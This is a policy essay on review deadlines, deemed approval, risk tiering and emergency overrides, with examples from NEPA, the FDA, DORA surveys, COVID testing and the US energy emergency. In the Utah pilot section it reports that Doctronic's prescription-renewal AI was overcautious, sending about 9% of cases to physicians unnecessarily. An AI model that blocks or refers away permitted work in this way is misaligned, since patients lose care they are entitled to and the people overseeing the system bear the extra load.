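France tried to make deemed approval the general rule. From 1864, if an office hadn't answered a request within four months, its silence counted as a refusal. This was an improvement at the time because it gave people a decision they could challenge in court. A 2013 law reversed the rule, so two months of silence now normally counts as approval.

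The French Sénat's *L'administration au service des usagers* (2021) reports that the number of procedures in which silence means yes rose from 303 to 1,148, or 38% of the total. The legal scholar Armand Desprairies counted 1,377 out of 3,009, or 46%. Silence means yes is the general rule, but by both counts it covers less than half of the procedures. Neither count shows how often officials let the time run out.

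Some exceptions are unavoidable. An agency's silence can count as approval of a building plan, but it can't set the amount of compensation the state owes someone. Other exceptions protect public order, national security and basic freedoms. The rules are so complicated that in 2019 the government admitted there was no complete list of which procedures treated silence as approval and which treated it as refusal. In a dispute over a dairy farm known as the "thousand cows", a lower court ruled that silence had meant approval, but two higher courts disagreed.

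The Sénat also worries about third parties. If an office loses a file, the applicant may get a permit that the law forbids, and a neighbor who would have objected may not hear about it in time.

### Ways around a clock

Most deadlines start running only when the application is complete, so an official who wants more time can ask for another document. Such requests can be legitimate. The UK government's *Planning Applications Process Final report* found that missing or incorrect information was the most common cause of delay, affecting 31 of 80 applications. A good rule makes the reviewer list everything that is missing at the start. In California, a city reviewing a resubmitted application can't demand anything it left out of its first request, according to the California Department of Housing and Community Development's *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026). If the applicant appeals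 and the city takes more than 60 days to answer, the application counts as complete.

Reviewers can also get applicants to restart the clock. Under the Clean Water Act, a state has at most a year to decide whether to certify that a hydroelectric dam meets its water quality rules, or it loses the right to decide. PacifiCorp, which owned several dams on the Klamath River, agreed with California and Oregon to withdraw and refile its request every year. It did so for more than a decade, each time in a one-page letter. The states and the company were using the time to arrange the removal of some of the dams, but the Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream, was not part of the agreement and sued.

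In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that refiling the same request did not restart the clock and that both states had lost their right to object. According to the ruling, 27 of the 43 dam license applications then before the commission were waiting for a state's certificate. Another appeals court later left part of the loophole open in *California State Water Resources Control Board v. FERC*. It found that a state keeps its right to object if applicants choose to withdraw their requests because they expect a refusal and the state merely goes along.

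When reviewers lose one way around a deadline, they may turn to another, such as denying the application. Six months after the *Hoopa Valley* ruling, California denied Yuba County's request for a certificate because two other environmental reviews were unfinished (FERC 2020). The denial was "without prejudice", so the county could apply again. The FDA can also reject a drug before its deadline. Carpenter and colleagues point out that this often just sends the work back to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation. Their study covers only approved drugs, so it can't show how often the FDA did this.

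Requiring specific reasons makes it harder for reviewers to meet a deadline by refusing more applications. A bill in Congress on upgrades to wireless equipment would make a local government cite the exact legal rule behind its objection, according to congress.wiki. Publishing refusal rates next to decision times would also help, by showing whether reviewers got faster by refusing more.

There is a good case for allowing one short extension if the applicant agrees. It lets the reviewer and applicant fix a small problem that would otherwise lead to a refusal and a fresh application. Unlimited extensions make the deadline meaningless, especially when applicants feel unable to say no. The English proposals would have ended repeated extensions, but the Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, opposed the restrictions.

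Rushing is harder to prevent because a hurried approval looks much like a careful one. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or sending some approvals from busy periods to a "holding tank" for a second review. Either would lose some of the time the deadline saved, but the second review could be limited to the drugs most likely to cause serious harm.

### More staff or a stricter deadline?

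A deadline can make an office do its work in a different order, but it can't add staff time. The *Planning Time and Performance Project* (2025) found that English planning officers use extensions because they have too many applications to process in time, which it attributes to a lack of staff.

The FDA's experience doesn't settle whether deadlines or staffing matters more, because the 1992 law introduced both deadlines and money for reviewers. The agency's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In the 2012 model, each additional employee is associated with a monthly approval rate about 0.1% higher, separate from the effect of the deadlines. Compounded over 1,000 employees, that makes the rate about 2.7 times as high, though because the 0.1% is rounded, the multiple could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.5. This is a correlation, but it suggests that staffing explains much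 of the faster approval that people credit to deadlines.

Hiring more reviewers also speeds up the work throughout, without a surge in the last month. But extra reviewers can't do much about an applicant who sends the wrong documents or an outside expert who answers late. Without a deadline, they may also use the extra time to ask more questions. It is probably safest to hire enough reviewers first and then set a deadline they can usually meet.

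### Which way should the default point?

Before the 1962 drug law, a new drug application was approved automatically if the FDA didn't act within 60 days. Frances Kelsey held off thalidomide under this rule by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the time run out. The 1962 law reversed the default, so a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

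When time runs out, letting the action go ahead is better if

(1−q)·W > q·H

where q is the share of late applications that are harmful, W is what a good one loses by waiting longer, and H is the damage that a harmful one does. Suppose that 10% of late antenna applications are bad, that a good one loses $5,000 by waiting, and that a bad one does $20,000 of damage before the city can have it removed. Approving them gains an average of $4,500 and costs $2,000, so silence should mean yes. If a bad antenna might bring down a pole and do $1 million of damage, the cost rises to $100,000 and silence should mean no.

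The share q has to be measured among the applications still undecided at the deadline, which may be much worse than the rest. If officials approve the easy ones first, mostly hard cases will remain. Deemed approval therefore works better when a backlog causes the delay than when the applications are difficult. It also gives dishonest applicants a reason to make their paperwork confusing.

The two mistakes also harm different people. An applicant whose good project is stuck can complain, but the people harmed by an automatic approval may not know that anyone applied. That is a strong reason to require public notice before a reviewer's silence counts as approval, even though the notice rules have made automatic approval harder to use in California.

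A missed deadline can also pass the decision to someone else. English applicants can appeal to a national inspectorate once a council runs out of time, so a slow council can't block a project indefinitely or let a dangerous one through by accident. However, the UK government's *Determining a planning application* allows up to 26 weeks for an appeal, twice as long as the council had.

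## Can the amount of review be matched to the risk?

The right amount of review, like the right default for a missed deadline, depends on how much damage a bad application could do. Risk tiering sorts actions by their possible harm and gives each class a different amount of scrutiny.

Suppose an office handles 900 small instructions and 100 large ones, and one in 1,000 of each is harmful. A harmful small instruction does $10,000 of damage and a harmful large one does $5 million. Reviewing an instruction costs $200, and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $200,000 and prevents an average of $254,500 of damage. Reviewing only the large ones costs $20,000 and still prevents an average of $250,000.

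The sorting doesn't have to be very accurate. Using tiers works better than reviewing everything unless more than about 70% of the harmful large instructions are sorted as small. Honest sorting mistakes will rarely be that common, but someone planning a fraud will always try to get a large instruction treated as small.

### Three working systems

NEPA has three tiers of review, which are categorical exclusions, environmental assessments and full impact statements. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies create most exclusions by identifying kinds of past activities that consistently did no significant harm. They make that judgment once for the whole class. The Government Accountability Office cites estimates by the Council on Environmental Quality that about 95% of NEPA reviews are exclusions, under 5% are assessments and under 1% are impact statements. The figures are estimates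 because agencies don't routinely count exclusions or assessments. The level of review seems to follow project size at least roughly. The Clean Air Task Force (2026) found that larger solar projects were more likely than smaller ones to get a higher level of review.

An exclusion has an exception for "extraordinary circumstances", in which a normally harmless action may have a significant effect. For example, a short footpath would normally qualify for an exclusion, but perhaps not if it crossed the last nesting site of a rare bird.

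American research on people also has three tiers of review. Federal rules exempt some low-risk studies, such as most anonymous surveys of adults. A study can get expedited review if it fits a published list and poses minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine checkup. One experienced member of the ethics board can then approve it or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. Most other studies go to a meeting of the full board.

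Most researchers whose studies are exempt from review still fill in a form and wait for an answer, because federal guidance advises universities not to let researchers decide for themselves that a study is exempt. In 2015 the government proposed an online tool that would have let researchers check for themselves, but it left the tool out of the final rule.

Many companies sort changes to their live software using ITIL, a popular set of guidelines for running computer services. A *standard* change is routine and approved in advance, such as renewing a security certificate by a documented procedure. A *normal* change needs individual approval, often from a change advisory board whose members are from outside the team that wrote it. An *emergency* change goes through a shorter approval process, and the paperwork is done afterward. Emergency changes are defined by urgency rather than risk, and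 a hurried repair to a failing system may be riskier than any change the board reviews.

### Do approval boards prevent failed releases?

The best-known evidence on these boards comes from *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people by DORA, a research program at Google Cloud. Respondents reported how often their organizations released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long repairs took, and what share of changes caused a failure. DORA found no evidence that approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose organizations required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers".

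The second finding is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. DORA ranked performance on all four measures together, and one of them is the time a change takes to reach users. Waiting for a board lengthens that time, so these organizations would score worse even if their boards did their job perfectly. Of the four measures, only the failure rate shows whether boards make releases safer.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release their changes in large batches, which do more damage when they fail, and the survey data supported this. A 2018 book by several of the same researchers also found no correlation between outside approval and failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all," but the missing correlation can't support a claim that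 strong.

The survey has several other weaknesses. DORA recruited people through contact lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample leans toward people who already favor fast, automated releases. It surveyed them only once, so the results don't show whether boards cause trouble or organizations with fragile systems set up boards after trouble. The failure rate also counts a brief glitch and a week-long outage equally, so a board that prevented one disaster a year would hardly change it.

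A separate survey, Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, also linked less rigid and less manual approval to more effective change management, though Puppet sells automation software. A large company could get much better evidence by sending a random half of its significant changes to the board and comparing the damage from each half.

DORA's current advice, in *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. It recommends that a colleague check every change, that automated tests catch common faults, and that teams flag risky changes early for extra scrutiny. The 2019 report adds that software can enforce fixed limits, for instance by blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. This approach still tiers review by risk, but it checks ordinary changes much more lightly.

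The newest surveys are mainly about AI. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed about 5,000 people in June and July 2025, found that teams that used more AI released more software, but their releases were less stable. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weak testing and slow feedback, which a larger volume of changes exposes. TechTarget reports that DORA measured outcomes differently from the year before, so the two years are hard to compare. A committee that meets weekly can't read all the extra changes, but the lower stability is a good reason not to release them without review.

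### Loosening review as a record builds

An organization that doesn't know how risky something is can start with strict review and relax it as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this with medical AI. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterward, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, physicians check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

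The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage and a looser final one. Two physicians must approve each early prescription, and the final stage is a monthly audit of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that makes it turn away patients such as minors or pregnant women. A severe adverse event brings back full review.

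A hundred cases without a dangerous mistake are fairly weak evidence that the AI is safe. If it made such mistakes with 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Five hundred cases without one would rule out error rates above about 0.6%, with about 95% confidence. That limit is probably low enough for acne cream, but it would be too high for blood thinners.

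Checking a sample is also much better at finding repeated faults than single ones. Suppose physicians check 100 of 1,000 prescriptions. If only one is bad, they have a 90% chance of missing it, but if 2% share a fault, they have an almost 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling therefore suits harms that are small or reversible, where the main aim is to correct the system before it repeats a mistake many times.

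The acne pilot runs until October 2027 and has no results yet, but there are results from an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, or 97% if a second physician's approval also counts. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, and the physicians thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious.

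Overall, the AI was too cautious in about 9% of cases, and in about 2% it recommended a renewal that neither physician accepted. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce wrongful blocks but could let more mistakes through.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase. The state seems willing to hold a company back, which matters because a fixed timetable would loosen the review regardless of the results.

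### Actions in the wrong tier

In April 2009 a federal agency approved BP's plan to drill the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico under a categorical exclusion, without a separate environmental study. A year later the well blew out, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in history. The exclusion had exceptions for relatively untested deep water and for unusual technology, but officials didn't apply them. A fuller study might not have prevented the blowout, which resulted largely from decisions made during drilling, but it could have led to better plans for containing a spill.

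Reviewers can also put a harmless action in too high a tier. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University studied a checklist that greatly reduced deadly infections in Michigan's intensive care units. The university had treated the study as exempt, but in 2007 the federal office that oversees ethics boards decided this was wrong, and the researchers stopped collecting data. A few months later the office said the study would probably have qualified for expedited review.

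The usual remedy is an exception that moves unusual cases up a tier. As Macondo showed, this can fail because someone must examine each case closely to find the unusual ones, and an exclusion saves time by skipping that examination. Utah's hard stops are more reliable in principle because the software applies them to every patient, but they cover only dangers that someone anticipated.

Narrower classes also help match review to risk. Doctronic could originally apply to leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah now requires 250 within each group of drugs, since a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence about antidepressants.

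### Splitting a large action into small ones

A developer can avoid a full study by presenting one large project as several small ones. To prevent this, agencies must review connected actions together. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had broken this rule by separately reviewing four upgrades to the same gas pipeline, but by then the company had finished all four. The rule may be even weaker since the Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* ruling, which told judges to defer to agencies about where one project ends and another begins.

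Adding up the pieces automatically is faster than going to court. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and they must add together a customer's deposits from the same day. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime, even if the money is legal. Enforcing this ban led to many wrongful seizures. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the money came from legal sources in about nine in ten of the seizures it sampled, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

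### Small harms that add up

Actions that really are minor can add up to serious harm, even when nobody is hiding anything. A critic of the Doctronic pilot warned in Fortune (2026) that a small error rate can do real harm at scale. At one error in 200, a million prescription renewals would produce 5,000 errors.

NEPA's old regulations addressed this by allowing exclusions only for actions that had no significant effect "individually or cumulatively", as the Federal Highway Administration explains. Courts sometimes enforced the test. In 2007 an appeals court ruled against an exclusion for thinning up to 1,000 acres of forest or burning up to 4,500, because the Forest Service had not properly assessed the combined effect of all the projects. But the council withdrew those regulations in 2025, and the definition of an exclusion that Congress added to the law in 2023 doesn't mention cumulative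 effects.

The total harm from many separate actions can't be added up unless someone counts the actions. Zapatka and Landau drew on a new public database from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the first to put many exclusions and longer reviews into a standard form. Utah requires each company to report monthly, which should make it much easier to notice a pattern and to set a limit on total errors.

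### Categories that only grow

Officials have good reasons to add exclusions to a list and few to remove them. Since 2023 an agency has also been able to adopt another agency's exclusions (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026). This avoids repeating work, but an exclusion that was safe for one agency's projects may not be safe for another's. Congress also adds exclusions, such as one in 2018 for wildfire prevention work on up to 3,000 acres of forest.

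The strict tier can grow in the same way. DORA warns that organizations often respond to a failed release by adding approvals, which slows every later change. The strict tier can also stay too large because nobody updates the rules. The government published its list of studies eligible for expedited ethics review in 1998 and didn't update it for at least 25 years.

Regularly checking the list should help in both directions, but only if someone is required to do it. After the Macondo spill, the Council on Environmental Quality (2010) advised agencies to review their exclusions at least every seven years, but the advice wasn't binding, and an exclusion stayed valid even if its agency skipped the review. An expiry date puts more pressure on officials. Utah's pilots end after 12 months unless the state extends them, which it can do at most twice. The state has already removed two drugs, butalbital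 and flecainide, from the list of those whose prescriptions Doctronic's AI may renew.

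## What should happen to checks in an emergency?

Utah can spend months checking an AI's acne prescriptions because a late cream does patients little harm. In an epidemic, a few weeks of checking can lead to thousands of deaths. In the cost test, an emergency raises c, the cost of each hour of delay, but it doesn't make a bad decision less harmful. The natural response is to shorten the wait while keeping as much of the examination as possible. In early 2020 the United States did nearly the opposite with its first coronavirus tests.

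### The missing tests of February 2020

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a test in mid-January, according to the health department's Office of Inspector General. The country's first official diagnosis came on January 20. On February 4 the health secretary declared that the emergency justified using unapproved tests, and the FDA authorized the CDC's test the same day.

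The declaration let the FDA accept weaker evidence than usual, but it also required hospital and university laboratories to get the agency's authorization before using coronavirus tests they had developed themselves. Normally, they could use their own tests without asking the FDA.

The CDC shipped its kits that week, and state laboratories soon found that many reacted even to samples without the virus. The CDC acknowledged the problem on February 12. This left most state laboratories without a working test. Other laboratories could have helped but did not have permission. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed an application to the FDA and learned that he also had to send a copy by post.

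On February 26 the FDA let laboratories use the CDC's kit without its faulty component. On February 29 it let qualified laboratories start using their own tests once they had checked them, if they applied for authorization within 15 business days. By then the CDC had reported testing fewer than 500 people, not counting those evacuated from abroad. South Korea, whose regulator had authorized a company's test on February 4, had tested tens of thousands. The rule held the other laboratories back for about 24 days, and infections multiply 64-fold in that time if they double every four days.

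Testing faced other obstacles besides the rule. Until late February the CDC told doctors to test mainly people who had been to China or had met a known patient, and laboratories later ran short of swabs and chemicals. The Washington Times (2020) quotes Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, telling Congress in March that the system was "not really geared to what we need right now".

The CDC had too few internal checks. The inspector general's audit, *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), attributes the faulty kits to weak internal controls. An earlier internal review found that the CDC shipped the kits even though a final check had suggested that about a third could fail. BuzzFeed News reports that former federal science officials demanded an overhaul of the agency. Whatever the merits of an overhaul, letting other laboratories work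 on tests from the start would have been a simpler way to keep one failure from stopping testing across the country.

The FDA then loosened its rules too much for antibody tests, which detect signs of a past infection. From March 16, companies could sell them after telling the agency that they had checked the tests themselves. More than 100 reached the market, many of them inaccurate, and in May the FDA began requiring the makers to apply for authorization. The February 29 rule was a better compromise because it covered only qualified laboratories and the FDA still examined their evidence afterward.

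### Would challenge trials have brought vaccines sooner?

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give some people the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose the volunteers to the virus, so they need far fewer people and far less time. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials for coronavirus vaccines. Tens of thousands of people later volunteered through the campaign group 1Day Sooner.

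Suppose one of these trials enrolled 200 healthy volunteers in their twenties, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. It would cause an average of 0.02 deaths. If starting vaccination a day earlier would save 1,000 lives, a 1 in 50,000 chance of gaining that day would be enough to offset that risk. Volunteers would also have time to think, unlike the heart attack patients in ISIS-2. Societies already let people take a comparable risk to donate a kidney to a stranger.

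Opponents replied that nobody could give properly informed consent to being infected with a disease that doctors had known for only a few months. There was no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill, and the long-term effects were unknown. A death might have turned the public against vaccines. These were good reasons for caution in March 2020, though they weakened as doctors learned more. The volunteers' willingness matters more here than in most disputes about delay, because they would have borne most of the danger themselves.

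The practical objections were stronger. A trial of a few hundred people in their twenties couldn't show how well a vaccine protected 80-year-olds, or reveal a side effect that affected one person in 50,000. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. Moderna's ordinary trial began on July 27 and produced its first results on November 16, less than four months later, partly because the virus was spreading so fast.

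Researchers also have to produce a suitable strain of the virus and find a dose that infects people without making them very ill. Britain announced funding for this in October 2020 and exposed its first volunteers in March 2021, when it was already vaccinating millions of people. About half of the 36 volunteers caught the virus. None became seriously ill, but some still had a weaker sense of smell six months later.

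Challenge trials would therefore have saved little time for the first vaccines unless governments had started preparing by early spring. Preparing would have been worthwhile even while the ethical argument continued, because it would have cost little, put no volunteer at risk and kept the option open.

### How RECOVERY started in nine days

Britain moved much faster with RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers at the University of Oxford drafted the plan on March 10, 2020, and the first patient joined nine days later. An ethics committee and the medicines regulator still approved the trial, but they reviewed it ahead of other applications, and one national ethics approval covered every hospital.

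The design also left less to review. Like ISIS-2, which also came from Oxford, RECOVERY was designed to answer a simple question with a very large number of patients. Doctors assigned treatments at random from a short list of mostly familiar drugs and recorded little more than who died, who left hospital and who needed a ventilator. The consent form was short, and if a patient was too ill to decide and no relative was available, a doctor unconnected with the trial could decide for them.

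In June the trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those who got it died, compared with 41% of those who didn't. The drug also helped patients on oxygen, but it didn't help those who could breathe without support, and may have harmed them. Doctors who gave it to everyone without a trial would probably have missed that difference.

The United States often put access to treatments ahead of evidence that they worked. By late August 2020, more than 70,000 patients had received blood plasma from people who had recovered from Covid-19, through a program with no comparison group. The RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned about 11,500 patients to plasma or usual care, found no benefit.

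RECOVERY had advantages that most trials lack. It tested drugs with known side effects, in a national health service with thousands of suitable patients, while much other research had stopped. Even so, it shows that a government can cut most of the waiting and still keep the review.

### Four kinds of override

An emergency override lets officials skip some of the usual checks rather than speed them up. American law has many such overrides, and they differ greatly in who may use them and for how long.

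| Override | Who invokes it | What officials can skip | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency use authorization | The health secretary declares the need, and the FDA decides on each product | Full proof that a product works | When the secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization |
| Emergency NEPA procedures at the Interior Department | An official in the department | The normal study, or the usual way of preparing it | No fixed date, but the rule covers only the immediate response |
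| Disaster emergency in Pennsylvania | The governor | Competitive bidding and some other state rules | After 21 days, unless the legislature extends it |
| National emergency | The president | Whatever the emergency powers in other laws allow | After a year, unless the president renews it |

To issue an emergency authorization, the FDA only has to conclude that a product *may* be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The agency can ask for more, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines, when it wanted at least two months of safety data after the final dose for half of the trial participants. But in March 2020 it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, on thin evidence. It revoked the authorization in June, ten days after the RECOVERY trial reported that the drug didn't work.

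An emergency override helped Pennsylvania reopen one of the busiest roads in the country in 12 days. On June 11, 2023, a tanker truck caught fire under Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and brought down part of the highway. Governor Josh Shapiro declared a disaster emergency the next day, which let the state skip bidding and hire a contractor already working nearby. Engineers designed the repair while crews cleared the wreckage. The crews then filled the gap with a lightweight material made from recycled glass, paved over it and reopened the road on June 23.

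Not every road can be built in 12 days. Pennsylvania was restoring a highway on the same spot, so it had no route to choose, no land to buy and few new environmental effects to study. The 12-day repair was also temporary, and the permanent bridge took months longer. Skipping competitive bidding probably made sense when each day of closure disrupted about 160,000 vehicles, but a state that did this routinely would probably overpay.

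A national emergency is much broader. Kranz (2026) explains in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* that the National Emergencies Act of 1976 doesn't define an emergency or require the president to produce evidence of one. A declaration grants no powers by itself, but it can unlock about 150 provisions in other laws, many of which have their own conditions.

### How governments use emergency powers

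The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt study emergency rules in constitutions around the world. In their 2024 book chapter, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, they count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. They compare the political difficulty of declaring an emergency with what the government gains. The difficulty depends on who can declare it, who else must agree and which events qualify. The gains may include powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press.

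Governments declare emergencies more often when the constitution makes it easy. In an earlier article with the same title, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) find that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. They also find signs that constitutional limits restrain even governments that took power in a coup, which is mildly encouraging because those governments have already shown little respect for the law.

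Many governments break the rules for declaring emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and judged 115, about one in seven, unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules, and unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. The figure excludes governments that declared an emergency lawfully and then abused it, so it understates how often emergency powers are abused.

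They found that among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely in countries whose parliaments have two chambers, which complicates the case for more veto players. One possible reason is that a government that expects a second chamber to refuse is more tempted to ignore it. Unlawful emergencies were also more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one, so a long list of permitted reasons doesn't seem to keep governments within the law.

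Emergency powers don't appear to save lives in natural disasters, a benefit that might have made them worth the danger. In data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, even when disasters affected similar numbers of people. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this pattern. Natural disasters are a fairly good test because governments don't choose when an earthquake happens.

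The powers may not have caused the deaths. The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which suggests that these constitutions may be more common in countries that handle disasters badly for other reasons. The data also combine very different powers, such as borrowing private boats for a flood rescue and censoring newspapers. But the data show no sign that suspending rights saves lives, and the burden of proof should fall on governments that want to suspend them.

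### The American energy emergency

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, citing high prices and growing demand for electricity. The declaration covers fossil fuels, nuclear power, hydropower and critical minerals, but leaves out wind, solar and electricity storage. In April the Department of the Interior (2025) announced emergency procedures under which environmental assessments would take about 14 days and impact statements about 28. The usual limits are one year and two years.

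Kranz describes three of the approvals that followed:

| Project | What the department approved | How it reviewed the project |
|---|---|---|
| Velvet-Wood, Utah | Reopening and expanding a uranium and vanadium mine | Met the 14-day target, with a week for tribes to comment and no public comment |
| Wildcat, Utah | Raising the capacity of an oil-loading site from 20,000 to 100,000 barrels a day | Published the assessment and the decision on the same day, without a draft or public comment |
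| Black Butte, Wyoming | Mining more than 9 million tons of additional federal coal | Wrote an impact statement in 28 days, taking comments only before there was any analysis to read |

A need for energy that will last for decades justifies changing the ordinary rules, as Congress did in 2023 when it set deadlines for NEPA reviews, but it is a poor reason to use powers meant for emergencies such as hurricanes. The best argument for the fast reviews is that data centers are increasing the demand for electricity, and mines and power plants take years to build, so a government that waits for a shortage will act too late. But the Black Butte expansion may take months or years to produce any coal and should then keep the mine going until 2039, so a few more months of review would have made little difference to the supply.

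The administration was also blocking electricity from other sources, though a government facing a severe shortage would normally want all the electricity it could get. In December 2025 it halted five large wind projects off the East Coast. *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* (Gerard, 2026) gives the example of Wyoming's Jackalope Wind project, which had been stuck in review since March 2024. On April 21, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the rule requiring the Interior Secretary to approve wind and solar decisions, and the department said it would appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Shouldn't Decide Interior's Permitting Rules, Burgum Says*, 2026).

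The clearest court ruling on the energy emergency concerns a different power, the Energy Department's authority to order a power plant to run for up to 90 days at a time during a shortage. Between 2020 and 2024 the department issued eight such orders, all in response to extreme weather and at the request of a power company or grid operator. None lasted more than four days. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to retire, the department ordered it to stay open, although no outside body had formally asked for this. The department then kept renewing the order.

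On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously that there was no real emergency under the law. PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard calling the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop". The department replied that its emergency orders had prevented blackouts and likely saved hundreds of lives, and that Campbell had supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during severe winter storms. That output shows the plant was useful, but not that there would have been blackouts without it. Keeping it open had cost about $259 million.

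The ruling should help opponents of the fast environmental reviews, though it interprets a different law. Interior's own rule limits its emergency procedures to actions needed for the immediate response. Columbia Law School's *Interior Clears a Path for Fossil Fuel Development without Environmental Review* (2025) warned from the start that most of the emergency authorities agencies could use didn't fit the situation and would be open to challenge. Colorado's Eagle County, which lost the *Seven County* case, has sued over Wildcat. According to Law360's *Colo. County Says DOI Skirted Review For Utah Oil Project* (2026), the county argues that a real emergency would require fast reviews for every energy project, whereas Interior uses them only when a developer asks.

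A group of states sued over the emergency order itself in May 2025. The Washington State Attorney General's Office says agencies previously reserved emergency procedures for actual emergencies, such as hurricanes and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In March 2026, the government asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order*. Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* reports that the judge wondered how courts should handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions." If opponents have to challenge those decisions one by one, many projects will be finished before a judge reviews them.

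### Which safeguards work?

The safeguard with the most evidence is requiring whoever wants emergency powers to get someone else's consent. Bjørnskov and Voigt's work suggests that governments declare fewer emergencies when declaring one is harder. In earthquakes and floods, where speed matters most, death tolls rose more steeply with the size of the disaster in countries where declaring an emergency was easy. Requiring consent therefore doesn't seem to increase deaths, though these are correlations. The results on two-chamber parliaments also suggest that some governments will respond to the requirement by breaking the rules.

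Whoever declares an emergency has to be truly separate from whoever uses the emergency powers. In the ancient Roman republic, a consul appointed a dictator for a crisis, normally for no more than six months, and for centuries dictators gave up their power on time. The American system for medicines has a weaker separation, because the health secretary who declares the need also oversees the FDA. Under the Interior Department's procedures, the same department decides that there is an emergency and then approves the projects. A request from outside can help if the people making it know whether there is an emergency. The grid operators who asked for the short orders in 2020–2024 knew whether they were running out of power, but a developer who wants a 14-day review is less likely to know whether there is an emergency.

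Automatic expiry is valuable only if the people using the powers can't renew them alone. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them by issuing a notice, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers. A 1983 Supreme Court decision made such votes subject to the president's veto, so Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber to end an emergency the president wants to keep. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

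Pennsylvania's 21-day limit is stronger because the legislature has to act to keep the emergency going. A 2019 bill from Senator Mike Lee would similarly have ended most national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. But a deadlocked legislature might let useful powers lapse during a disaster. An expiry date also fails once a leader controls the legislature. The 1933 law that let Hitler's government rule without parliament had a four-year limit, and a parliament he controlled renewed it.

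An end date can instead depend on when the problem is fixed. In 2005 the Energy Department ordered a coal plant near Washington, D.C., to produce more power, but only when one of two power lines was out of service. It refused a request to run the plant around the clock and ended the orders when new lines were due to be ready. In 2017 it kept two coal units in Virginia running through a 90-day order and six extensions, until a new transmission line was finished. These overrides lasted much longer than a few days, but anyone could tell when they were no longer needed.

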